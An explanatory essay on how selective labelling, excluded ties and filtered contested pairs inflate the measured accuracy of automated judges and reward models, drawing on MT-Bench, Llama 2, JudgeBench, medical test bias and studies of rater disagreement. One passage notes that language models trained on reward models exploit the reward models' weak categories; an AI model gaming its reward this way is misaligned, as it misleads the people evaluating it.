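Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, examines a case closer to bail. A system that sorts bank customers' queries into categories receives feedback only on whether the category it chose was right, so a wrong choice does not reveal the correct one. A common practice is to retrain such a system on its confirmed successes and discard its failures. Yuan simulated this with a small language model that chose a category at random a tenth of the time, so that every category had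 some chance of being tried.

After retraining only on its successes, the model was at least 95% confident in its answers to 91.6% of queries, and about 6% of those answers were wrong. A version that was also trained on its failures was that confident for only 74.3% of queries, and 1.4% of those answers were wrong. If a company had people check only the answers below 95% confidence, they would check 84 of every 1,000 answers from the first model and miss 53 errors. With the second model, they would check 257 and miss about 10.

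## How much does this selection distort measured accuracy?

When people label mostly clear cases, an automated judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which outputs they chose, so it can differ from the judge's accuracy across all outputs.

### An average with the wrong weights

If 600 of 1,000 outputs are clear cases and 400 are unclear, a judge that is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the unclear ones gets 570 + 240 = 810 right. Its true accuracy is 81%.

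If 90% of the clear outputs but only 10% of the unclear ones are labelled, the dataset contains 540 clear outputs and 40 unclear ones. The judge is right on 513 of the clear outputs and 24 of the unclear ones, so its measured accuracy is 537 out of 580, or 92.6%. Clear outputs make up 93% of the labelled dataset, compared with 60% of all outputs.

For any number of kinds of output, the formula is

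measured accuracy = Σ sₖλₖaₖ / Σ sₖλₖ

where sₖ is the share of kind k among the outputs in use, λₖ is its labelling rate and aₖ is the judge's accuracy on it. If all the labelling rates are equal, they cancel out and leave the true accuracy, Σ sₖaₖ.

With only two kinds, the error is the product of two differences:

measured − true accuracy = (clear share in dataset − clear share in use) × (accuracy on clear − accuracy on unclear)

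In the example this is 0.331 × 0.35, or 11.6 percentage points.

The two labelling rates affect measured accuracy only through their ratio. The table shows the same judge's measured accuracy at different ratios. The ratio of 2.3 comes from the invented labelling project described near the start.

| Labelling rate of clear outputs compared with unclear ones | Clear share of the dataset | Measured accuracy |
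|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 14% | 65.0% |
| Equal | 60% | 81.0% |
| 2.3 times | 78% | 87.2% |
| 9 times | 93% | 92.6% |
| Only clear outputs labelled | 100% | 95.0% |

A project that sends people mostly doubtful outputs can therefore make the judge look 16 points worse than it is.

The ratio of nine is an assumption, and real filters may be milder. Nvidia's two rules for HelpSteer2-Preference removed about 30% of the pairs. If a filter removed 300 of the 1,000 outputs here, all of them unclear, the judge would be right on 630 of the remaining 700, or 90%. A real filter would also remove some clear cases, which would reduce the distortion, but earlier steps such as skipping could add to it.

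As with volunteered feedback, more labels selected the same way would not reduce the 11.6-point error. A random sample of 12 outputs would typically estimate accuracy at least as well as the 580 selected ones, with an error of about 11 points.

The formula also assumes that the labelled outputs of each kind resemble the unlabelled ones. If raters chose the easiest tenth of the unclear outputs, and the judge was right on 80% of those, its measured accuracy would rise to 94%.

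### When the weaker judge comes first

Selection may distort the measured accuracy of two judges by different amounts, which matters even to a team that only wants to choose between them. For example, if judge A is right on 97% of clear outputs and 50% of unclear ones, while judge B is right on 94% and 65%, a sample with too few unclear outputs will favour A.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
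| All 1,000 outputs | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| The 580 labelled outputs | 93.8% | 92.0% |

Judge B is 4.2 points more accurate across all outputs, but judge A scores 1.8 points higher on the selected data. A is 3 points more accurate on clear outputs and B is 15 points more accurate on unclear ones, so A scores higher whenever the dataset has more than five clear outputs for every unclear one. With the true mixture of 600 clear outputs to 400 unclear ones, this happens when clear outputs are labelled at more than 3.3 times the rate of unclear ones.

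A lead of 1.8 points is about ten outputs out of 580, and a careful team might attribute it to chance. A larger dataset with the same selection would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Selection between clear and unclear outputs can't reverse the ranking if one judge is better on both kinds, so a team can guard against a wrong ranking by reporting each judge's accuracy on the two kinds separately.

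Real benchmarks can also rank judges in the wrong order, though selection isn't always the only cause. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model. Each reward model chose a better and a worse reply to each of 8,000 prompts, and one copy learned from those choices through DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models, then voted on the trained copies' replies. The reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce language models that users rated lower. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the model they started from, although those differences were within the margin of error.

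Frick and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often create the losing reply by damaging a good one, or by changing the prompt to force a mistake. The resulting errors may not look like those a reward model encounters in training. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out unclear pairs, and nine reward models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Still, it shows that a high score on curated pairs can be a poor guide to choosing a reward model.

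### GPT-4 and people, with and without ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an influential study of automated judges, reported agreement between GPT-4 and human judges both with and without the votes that involved a tie. Six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of a test called MT-Bench. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and could call a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

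On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes. Excluding votes with a tie on either side left 859 and raised agreement to 85%. Agreement between people rose similarly, from 63% of 721 votes to 81% of 479. The paper's abstract reports only agreement without ties, as "over 80%".

GPT-4 and people agreed on about 32% of the omitted votes. They agreed on about 886 of all 1,343 votes (66%) and on about 730 of the 859 votes without ties (85%), which leaves about 156 agreements among the other 484. Because the published percentages are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. The same calculation for pairs of people gives 27%.

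GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 32% of the omitted votes, more than twice the rate expected by chance. In each of these votes, at least one of the two called a tie, so they could agree only if both did. This makes the chance rate lower than the one in three expected across all votes. Two raters choosing at random among three options would both call a tie one time in nine, and at least one would do so five times in nine, so they would agree on one in five of the votes that involve a tie. GPT-4 and the human raters called ties less often than random raters would, which lowers the chance rate further, to about 14%. They still disagreed on about two thirds of the omitted votes.

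Part of the rise from 66% to 85% comes from having fewer options, since a random guess is right a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Using those rates as chance agreement in the kappa formula gives 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without, so an improvement remains after correcting for chance.

When Zheng and colleagues compared three AI models' judgments with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties also made weak judges look nearly as good as strong ones.

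| Judge | Agreement on all votes | Agreement without ties | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4's lead over Claude shrinks from 11 points on the first score to 3 on the second. The weaker judges gave inconsistent verdicts more often when the answers were swapped, and the rule counted those verdicts as ties, which the second score excludes. The second score therefore covers a different set of votes for each judge, and more of the difficult votes are left out for an unreliable judge. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and an early version of Claude 24%.

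Leaving out ties affects the study's comparison between GPT-4 and people less than it affects the 85% figure. On the second part of the questions, people agreed with each other on 67% of all votes and with GPT-4 on 66%. Without ties, the figures were 82% and 85%. On either measure, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The 85% would mislead only someone who expected the same agreement on every pair, including close ones.

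Among the votes without ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended on how clear the comparison was. It was about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched and rose to nearly 100% as the gap between their win rates grew. A judge can therefore score very high if the test mainly compares strong chatbots with weak ones.

### Accuracy by margin

Meta published a similar breakdown for its Llama 2 reward models in 2023. One model predicted which reply people would find more helpful, and the other predicted which they would find safer. The table shows how often each model chose the same reply as the rater, with the first tested on pairs rated for helpfulness and the second on pairs rated for safety.

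| Rater's verdict on the preferred reply | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These figures give the minimum effect of a real filter. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model only on pairs from the top two levels. If Meta had tested the Llama 2 models on those two levels alone, the helpfulness model would have scored between 67.5% and 80.7%, and the safety model between 76.3% and 94.3%. The helpfulness score would be at least 4 points higher than on all pairs, and the safety score at least 12 points higher, without any change to either model.

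A low score on close pairs may reflect disagreement among raters rather than a poor reward model. If 55% of careful raters would choose reply A, a reward model that always chooses A will match a randomly chosen rater only 55% of the time, which is the best any model can do. The 54.7% in the table could come from a poor model or from a good one tested on nearly random labels. Meta noted that its raters also agreed with each other less on similar replies.

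Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving a chatbot. This is a serious reason to worry less about the lower rows, because choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good replies does the user little harm. But the margin records how different the replies seemed to the rater, who may lack the knowledge to tell them apart. Two answers about a tenant's deposit may seem equally good to a rater who doesn't know that one of them omits an exception in the law, and a tenant who relies on that answer could lose the deposit.

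In a later benchmark, accuracy was almost no lower on similar replies. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons of replies by 20 leading models and excluded ties when calculating accuracy. GPT-4o chose the same reply as the user in 67.7% of the remaining pairs and 67.2% of those with similar replies. For Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, the figures were 66.6% and 65.8%. No judge's accuracy fell by more than about 2 points, and a few judges did slightly better on the similar pairs.

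With a gap this small, selection hardly affects measured accuracy. If half of the pairs had similar responses and the dataset lost all of them, GPT-4o's measured accuracy would rise by only half a point. The gap may be small because excluding ties had already removed the closest pairs. The 20 models were also all strong, so many of the remaining pairs may have been close too. Responses with similar wording can also differ in quality, since two almost identical programs can differ in whether they run.

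The same benchmark shows that other kinds of selection could distort measured accuracy more. GPT-4o scored 68.5% on both hard and easy prompts, but only 52.7% on pairs in which the user had preferred the shorter reply. A simple baseline that favours long replies fell from 59.8% overall to 6.1% on those pairs. Nemotron-4-340B, a large reward model from Nvidia, scored 59.3% overall, slightly below the baseline, but 62.7% on those pairs, the highest of any judge.

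If raters or filters removed mainly pairs of that kind, most judges would look better than they are and Nemotron would look worse. A team that checks only whether it has enough difficult prompts could miss this. To find which kinds of output matter, it has to look for large differences in the judge's accuracy between them.

### Newer judges and harder answers

Research on more recent judges has often focused on difficult items. For *JudgeBench*, for example, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o hard questions with known answers several times each. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs, of which 154 were on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

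Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing on these pairs. Tan and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, but they counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. On MT-Bench, the same behaviour would have counted as a tie and been excluded from the higher agreement figure.

Like other tests built from a model's failures, JudgeBench doesn't show how often GPT-4o misjudges ordinary replies, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its pairs of replies may be especially hard for GPT-4o. The pairs may still be clear cases, since each has one objectively correct reply. Experts with enough time could identify it, though a hurried crowd worker might prefer the reply that sounds more plausible.

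*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) found that errors on hard items can change which AI model comes first. The study gave five models 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Two automated judges then compared the models' final answers with reference answers. One was Omni-Judge, a small model released with the original problem set, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For all five models, the judges' results differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

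The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these. They excluded disagreements caused by faulty problems or reference answers, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. In most of these errors, it misjudged whether two formulas were equivalent, sometimes when they differed only by an unsimplified fraction.

For GPT-5, most of these disagreements cancelled out in the total. Omni-Judge scored it at 83.5% and GPT-5 mini at 84.5%, which implies that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The disagreements didn't cancel out for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 83.4% with Omni-Judge and 89.9% with GPT-5 mini, enough to move it from third place to first. A developer who had checked Omni-Judge only on the easier problems would have had less warning of this difference.

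GPT-5 mini also rejected some right answers, because it was told to treat the reference answer as correct and the reference was sometimes wrong. The mathematicians checked only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so they couldn't find mistakes that both judges made. Neither this study nor *JudgeBench* sorts pairs by how strongly people preferred one reply over the other, so neither can show how steeply a newer judge's accuracy falls as that preference weakens.

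### Spectrum bias and verification bias

Medical researchers described both main forms of this problem decades ago. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test may perform differently in practice if the study that evaluated it included too narrow a range of patients. Researchers now call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the line between healthy and ill. It gives the example of a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or are friends and relatives who very probably aren't. The test would look less accurate in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

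The effect can be large. A test's positive likelihood ratio is the chance of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the chance in someone without it. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which this ratio was 17.0 among patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 among those with higher blood pressure. If a patient had a 20% chance of the disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 81% in the first group but only 49% in the second.

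The way researchers recruit patients can produce the same kind of error. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately often include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* compares 487 studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. This ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people as in other studies. A difference that large would make a test that is right for 80% of both sick and healthy people appear right for 90%.

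The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The evidence is firmer for studies that didn't enrol every suitable patient in turn. Their odds ratios were 1.5 times as high as those of studies that did, with a range from 1.0 to 2.1, which would make the same 80% look like 83%.

Verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983, arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable examination used to check it. For example, a doctor may order an invasive biopsy for most patients with a positive scan but few with a negative one. Similarly, an AI developer may use an automated judge to flag harmful replies and have staff check mainly the flagged ones.

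Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The judge flags 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 harmless replies. Staff check all 125 flagged replies and a random fifth of the other 875, which would contain, on average, 4 harmful replies and 171 harmless ones. Based on the checked replies, the judge seems to catch 95% of harmful replies (80 of 84), but it actually catches 80%. It seems to clear 79% of harmless replies (171 of 216), but it actually clears 95%.

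In the checked replies, 64% of the flagged ones and 2.3% of the unflagged ones are harmful, and the selection distorts neither rate, since both are correct for the full thousand. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, such predictive values stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the reliable examination, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. Similarly, if staff picked out unflagged replies that looked suspicious, the 2.3% would be too high.

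The medical comparison has limits. Whether a patient has a disease is usually a question of fact, even when doctors must choose a blood sugar cutoff. An unclear AI output may have several acceptable labels, so the judge's accuracy on it can be hard to define. The population of AI outputs also changes faster than a population of patients. Meta's raters saw more and more close pairs as Llama 2 improved, so a judge's accuracy measured on an early batch could be out of date within months.

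Another difference from testing for a disease is that developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, so the language models adapt to the test. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. In their experiment, a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted users' later votes better than its average accuracy did.

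Training could therefore make the missing kinds of output more common. If it raised the share of unclear outputs in the first example from 40% to 60%, the judge's true accuracy would fall from 81% to 74%, but the judge would still score 92.6% on the old dataset of 580 labelled outputs.

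## What is lost when disagreement between raters is removed?

The calculations so far counted a judge's verdict on an unclear output as either right or wrong. That makes sense if the output has a correct label that raters struggle to find. But raters may also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. In that case, a dataset builder who deletes the output, or keeps only the majority's label, throws away accurate information about what people want.

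### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagree, using the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that had previously published only merged labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and they could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters had marked each reply separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in marks as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also restored the items that Nvidia had excluded because of high disagreement, bringing HelpSteer2 to about 12,000 pairs.

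One study called preferences "diverging" when raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

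| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Advice on gold or silver necklaces in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
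| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | A reply about hitting pets rejects the idea or lists acceptable ways | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | A garbled sum that one reply declines and the other attempts | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A prejudiced question that one reply corrects more directly | 20% | 0% |
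| Mistakes in a reply | The wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters favour long replies on average, but that average hides the raters who preferred short ones. Disagreements about safety and refusals were much more common in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests.

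Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from rater error. They say that more than 75% of disagreements were influenced by factors such as length, technical level or an underspecified prompt.

### How much of it is plain error?

Mistakes in the chatbot's reply played a part in the disagreement in 14% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. One rater may have missed a mistake that another noticed, which is a rater error, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. The samples were also small. Even if the 24% came from 100 pairs, the true share could be from about 17% to 33%.

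Some disagreements attributed to other causes may be rater errors. The causes were inferred from the replies, without asking the raters, so a wrong click on a pair with one long and one short reply would look like a disagreement about length. Zhang and colleagues classified only contested pairs, so their figures don't show whether replies differ in length less often when raters agree. Their own agreement on the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for each dataset.

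The 39% figure doesn't rule out error either. If four raters each picked the wrong reply by accident 10% of the time, at least one of them would dissent on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴). Significant preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as accidents. But the ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their minds when they repeated their comparisons after three days, which a stable difference in taste wouldn't explain.

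An article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an attempt to separate raters' inconsistency from their opinions. The researchers looked at how consistently each rater labelled similar language and kept that rater's most common answer, which removes occasional slips but preserves differences between people. When they tested existing AI classifiers against these labels, the scores fell from nearly perfect to 62% accuracy for misinformation and an AUROC of 0.73 for toxicity.

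For toxicity, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fall to 0.73 suggests that, for contested labels like these, a lot of disagreement remains after the raters' inconsistency is removed.

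Error better explains disagreement about other labels. The computer scientist Mitchell Gordon told Stanford HAI that when people disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, one of them has often made a mistake. Raters can disagree in both ways about a chatbot's reply to a tenant about a deposit. They may disagree about whether it states the legal deadline correctly, which is a matter of fact, or about whether it should run to three paragraphs, which depends on the tenant.

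### Decisive scores for contested pairs

A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, so its scores can't distinguish a pair of replies that leaves every rater indifferent from a pair that splits them. Ideally, the model would give the two replies similar scores in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

A model trained on merged labels can score two replies almost as far apart when raters disagree about which is better as when they agree. One model that had learned to predict HelpSteer2's merged marks scored the replies an average of 1.57 points apart when no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 1.34 apart when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. When most raters saw a tie, the gap was 0.86. Training on every rater's vote instead of the merged label didn't solve this problem.

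A likely reason is that strongly contested pairs differ in some obvious way, such as length. If 55% of tenants want a long, detailed reply and 45% want a short one, a reward model can learn to score the detailed reply much higher. A chatbot trained on those scores will then write long replies for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger when opinions are more spread out. The difference between the rewards for replies A and B then has a mean of μ(A) − μ(B) and a standard deviation of

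√(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B))

where ρ allows for the fact that a rater tends to give similar marks to similar replies. In training, a difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 points or more counts as a significant preference. Anything in between is a slight preference.

Suppose two replies have equal mean rewards. If the difference in their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two replies. A single-score model would give a difference of zero in both cases.

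Another version predicts the probability that a reply will get each of HelpSteer2's five marks. It multiplies the probabilities of the lowest and highest marks and flags the reply as divisive if the product is high, which means both marks are likely.

Zhang and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well each model separated strongly contested pairs from agreed ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair. For single-score models, they treated a smaller gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of more disagreement.

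| Type of reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single-score model | 0.458 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Chance of each mark | not applicable | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, the gain would be 0.12 if measured against a larger single-score model from another team, which had reached 0.494. The distributional model is still a crude detector of disagreement, because even at an AUROC of 0.648 it would rank an agreed pair as more contested than a contested one about 35% of the time.

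Providing the extra information reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. The mean-and-spread model predicted raters' choices about as often as the standard model on both datasets, while the version that predicts each mark was about two points less accurate on HelpSteer2. Both versions need the individual votes for training, so they cannot be trained on a dataset with only the majority label.

### Automated judges and ties

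Automated judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to an automated judge that could call a tie. It picked a winner in 76% of the pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, about as often as when raters agreed on the winner (73%). The judge called ties mainly when the replies were similar, and it picked a winner in 43% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie.

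Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, found even fewer ties. They studied 5,103 votes on single-question comparisons from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for AI systems that search the web. Users called 31.9% of the comparisons ties (20.5% between good answers and 11.4% between bad ones), while GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties.

GPT-4.1 picked the answer that the user had rejected in 1,102 (32%) of the comparisons in which the user chose a winner. The published counts imply that it called a tie in only about 140 (9%) of the 1,628 comparisons that users considered tied.

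The instructions probably explain part of this. GPT-4.1 had to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Users had a button for when they found both answers useless, but GPT-4.1's instructions didn't cover that case and even required it to explain why each answer was correct. The 4.25% is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4.1 judges with these instructions, but weaker evidence of what it could do with better ones.

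Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tried a method that declares ties more readily. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12 per comparison, and checked which ones each answer included. If the two answers' scores differed by no more than 0.07, the comparison counted as a tie. This method picked the user's rejected answer only 817 times, but it also picked the user's preferred answer less often. When both the user and the method chose a winner, they agreed 70% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4.1's direct verdicts. Most of the reduction in reversals therefore came from declaring more ties.

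One of the queries was just "Potatoes". One answer covered history and nutrition, and the other covered varieties and cooking. The user preferred the cooking answer, but the history answer had the higher fact count. The mismatch probably arose because the query can be read either way.

### Why remove contested prompts from a benchmark?

Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement is informative, but they recommend removing contested items from general tests of a model's ability when an automated judge does the scoring. They worry that these items would be unfair to models with a consistent policy. A developer might train a chatbot to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, or to ask what the user meant when a request is ambiguous. Many people would accept such a reply, but an automated judge may mark it down every time.

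The results showed signs of this bias. In contested MultiPref pairs where one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It also preferred refusals that suggested professional help to those that just said the model couldn't comply. On underspecified prompts from another dataset, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for replies that asked for clarification.

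Zhang and colleagues then used a distributional reward model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an automated judge. They read the 50 that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of these, some AI models had complied and others had refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different reply in five of the six.

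Removing such prompts keeps models from losing points on a general score for following a defensible policy. But the shortened benchmark would no longer test how models handle ambiguous and borderline requests. People also need to check the search results, since at least 21 of the 50 flagged prompts had neither of the two problems the team was looking for. Zhang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders examine the flagged prompts before removing them.

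### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

A labelling form can also remove disagreement before any filtering, by making each rater choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues call an item indeterminate when a rater could reasonably give it more than one label. They compare the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

Their model of a forced choice has two steps. A rater starts with a set of answers that he or she would accept after careful thought, but may overlook one or include one by mistake. The rater then picks a single answer from what remains. In symbols,

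recorded choices = F × (E × acceptable answers)

where E is a table of the chances of each error and F is a table of the chances that a rater with a given set of answers will pick each one. The recorded choices mix real differences of opinion with mistakes and with habits of choosing.

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant, "Your landlord is a parasite", and 100 raters must label the reply "toxic" or "not toxic". Thirty accept only "toxic", 30 accept only "not toxic", and 40 find both labels reasonable. Nobody makes an error. If a quarter of those 40 choose "toxic", that label gets 40 votes and "not toxic" gets 60. A majority vote therefore makes "not toxic" the gold label, although 70 of the 100 raters would have accepted "toxic".

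Now compare two automated judges, each of which labels the reply 100 times.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Forced choice of "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Judge A agrees with the raters about which labels are reasonable for the reply, but chooses "toxic" three quarters of the time when both labels seem reasonable. Standard validation marks its majority verdict as wrong. Judge B passes because its forced choices match the raters' exactly. If the company's policy is to block any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, judge A correctly blocks this one and judge B wrongly lets it through.

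Nobody could detect this problem from the forced choices, because the raters and judge B both produced 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 against. The company also has to choose the threshold. For a children's chatbot, it might block replies that only 20% of raters could call toxic, and judge B would then make the right decision too.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. They looked at two uses for a judge, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have a certain property. The judge that standard validation selected performed up to 31% worse than the one that they selected with response sets. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues' software guide, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came only fourth under the standard method. (A first draft, *Validating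 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34% from a smaller test with five models.)

The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumption about human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess what else the raters would have accepted. They varied how many of the raters who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the landlord example, this share is 30 out of 60, or 50%. When the share was below roughly 20% to 30%, their method did only slightly better than the best measure based on the full spread of forced choices. The experiments do show directly that AI models differ in how they choose between acceptable answers, because the models gave both kinds of rating.

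A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. For existing datasets, Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate how raters choose, and that selecting judges with this estimate worked almost as well as selecting them with complete information. They don't know how much extra work response sets would create. Marking both "yes" and "no" might save a hesitant rater time, but considering every option on a long list could take longer.

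### Occupations that benchmarks miss

Raters can disagree only about subjects that someone has decided to test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates which kinds of work AI benchmarks cover, using the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks in which AI systems do work instead of answering exam questions. An AI model matched each test item to tasks on the list, and a task counted as covered if it matched at least five items.

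By this measure, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or 5%. Only 208 occupations (23%) had any covered tasks. The table shows some of the 22 groups of occupations.

| Group of occupations | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
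| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six groups had no covered occupations. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, although this figure relies on an AI model's guesses about how long people spend on each task.

Mercor supplies experts to AI laboratories, so it benefits if the laboratories believe they need more expert data. Its own benchmarks are among the 29, but it states the map's main limits openly. The list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look too low, and Mercor can't say by how much. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks for each group, which hides some of the coverage of software work, and left out tests that leading models have nearly solved.

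*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 43 benchmarks with 72,342 test items to 1,016 occupations. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a news summary of similar research, reports that the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 452 benchmarks covered 24 of 41 broad activities (59%). The other 17 were physical or managerial.

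These shares are far higher than Mercor's 5% largely because the categories are broader. A single test of any kind of care work can count as covering "assisting and caring for others", while Mercor's list splits that work into many specific tasks. A broad category can also look better covered than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* assigns 21 benchmarks to assisting and caring for others, but nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so a model could do well on all nine without anyone checking the advice it gives patients.

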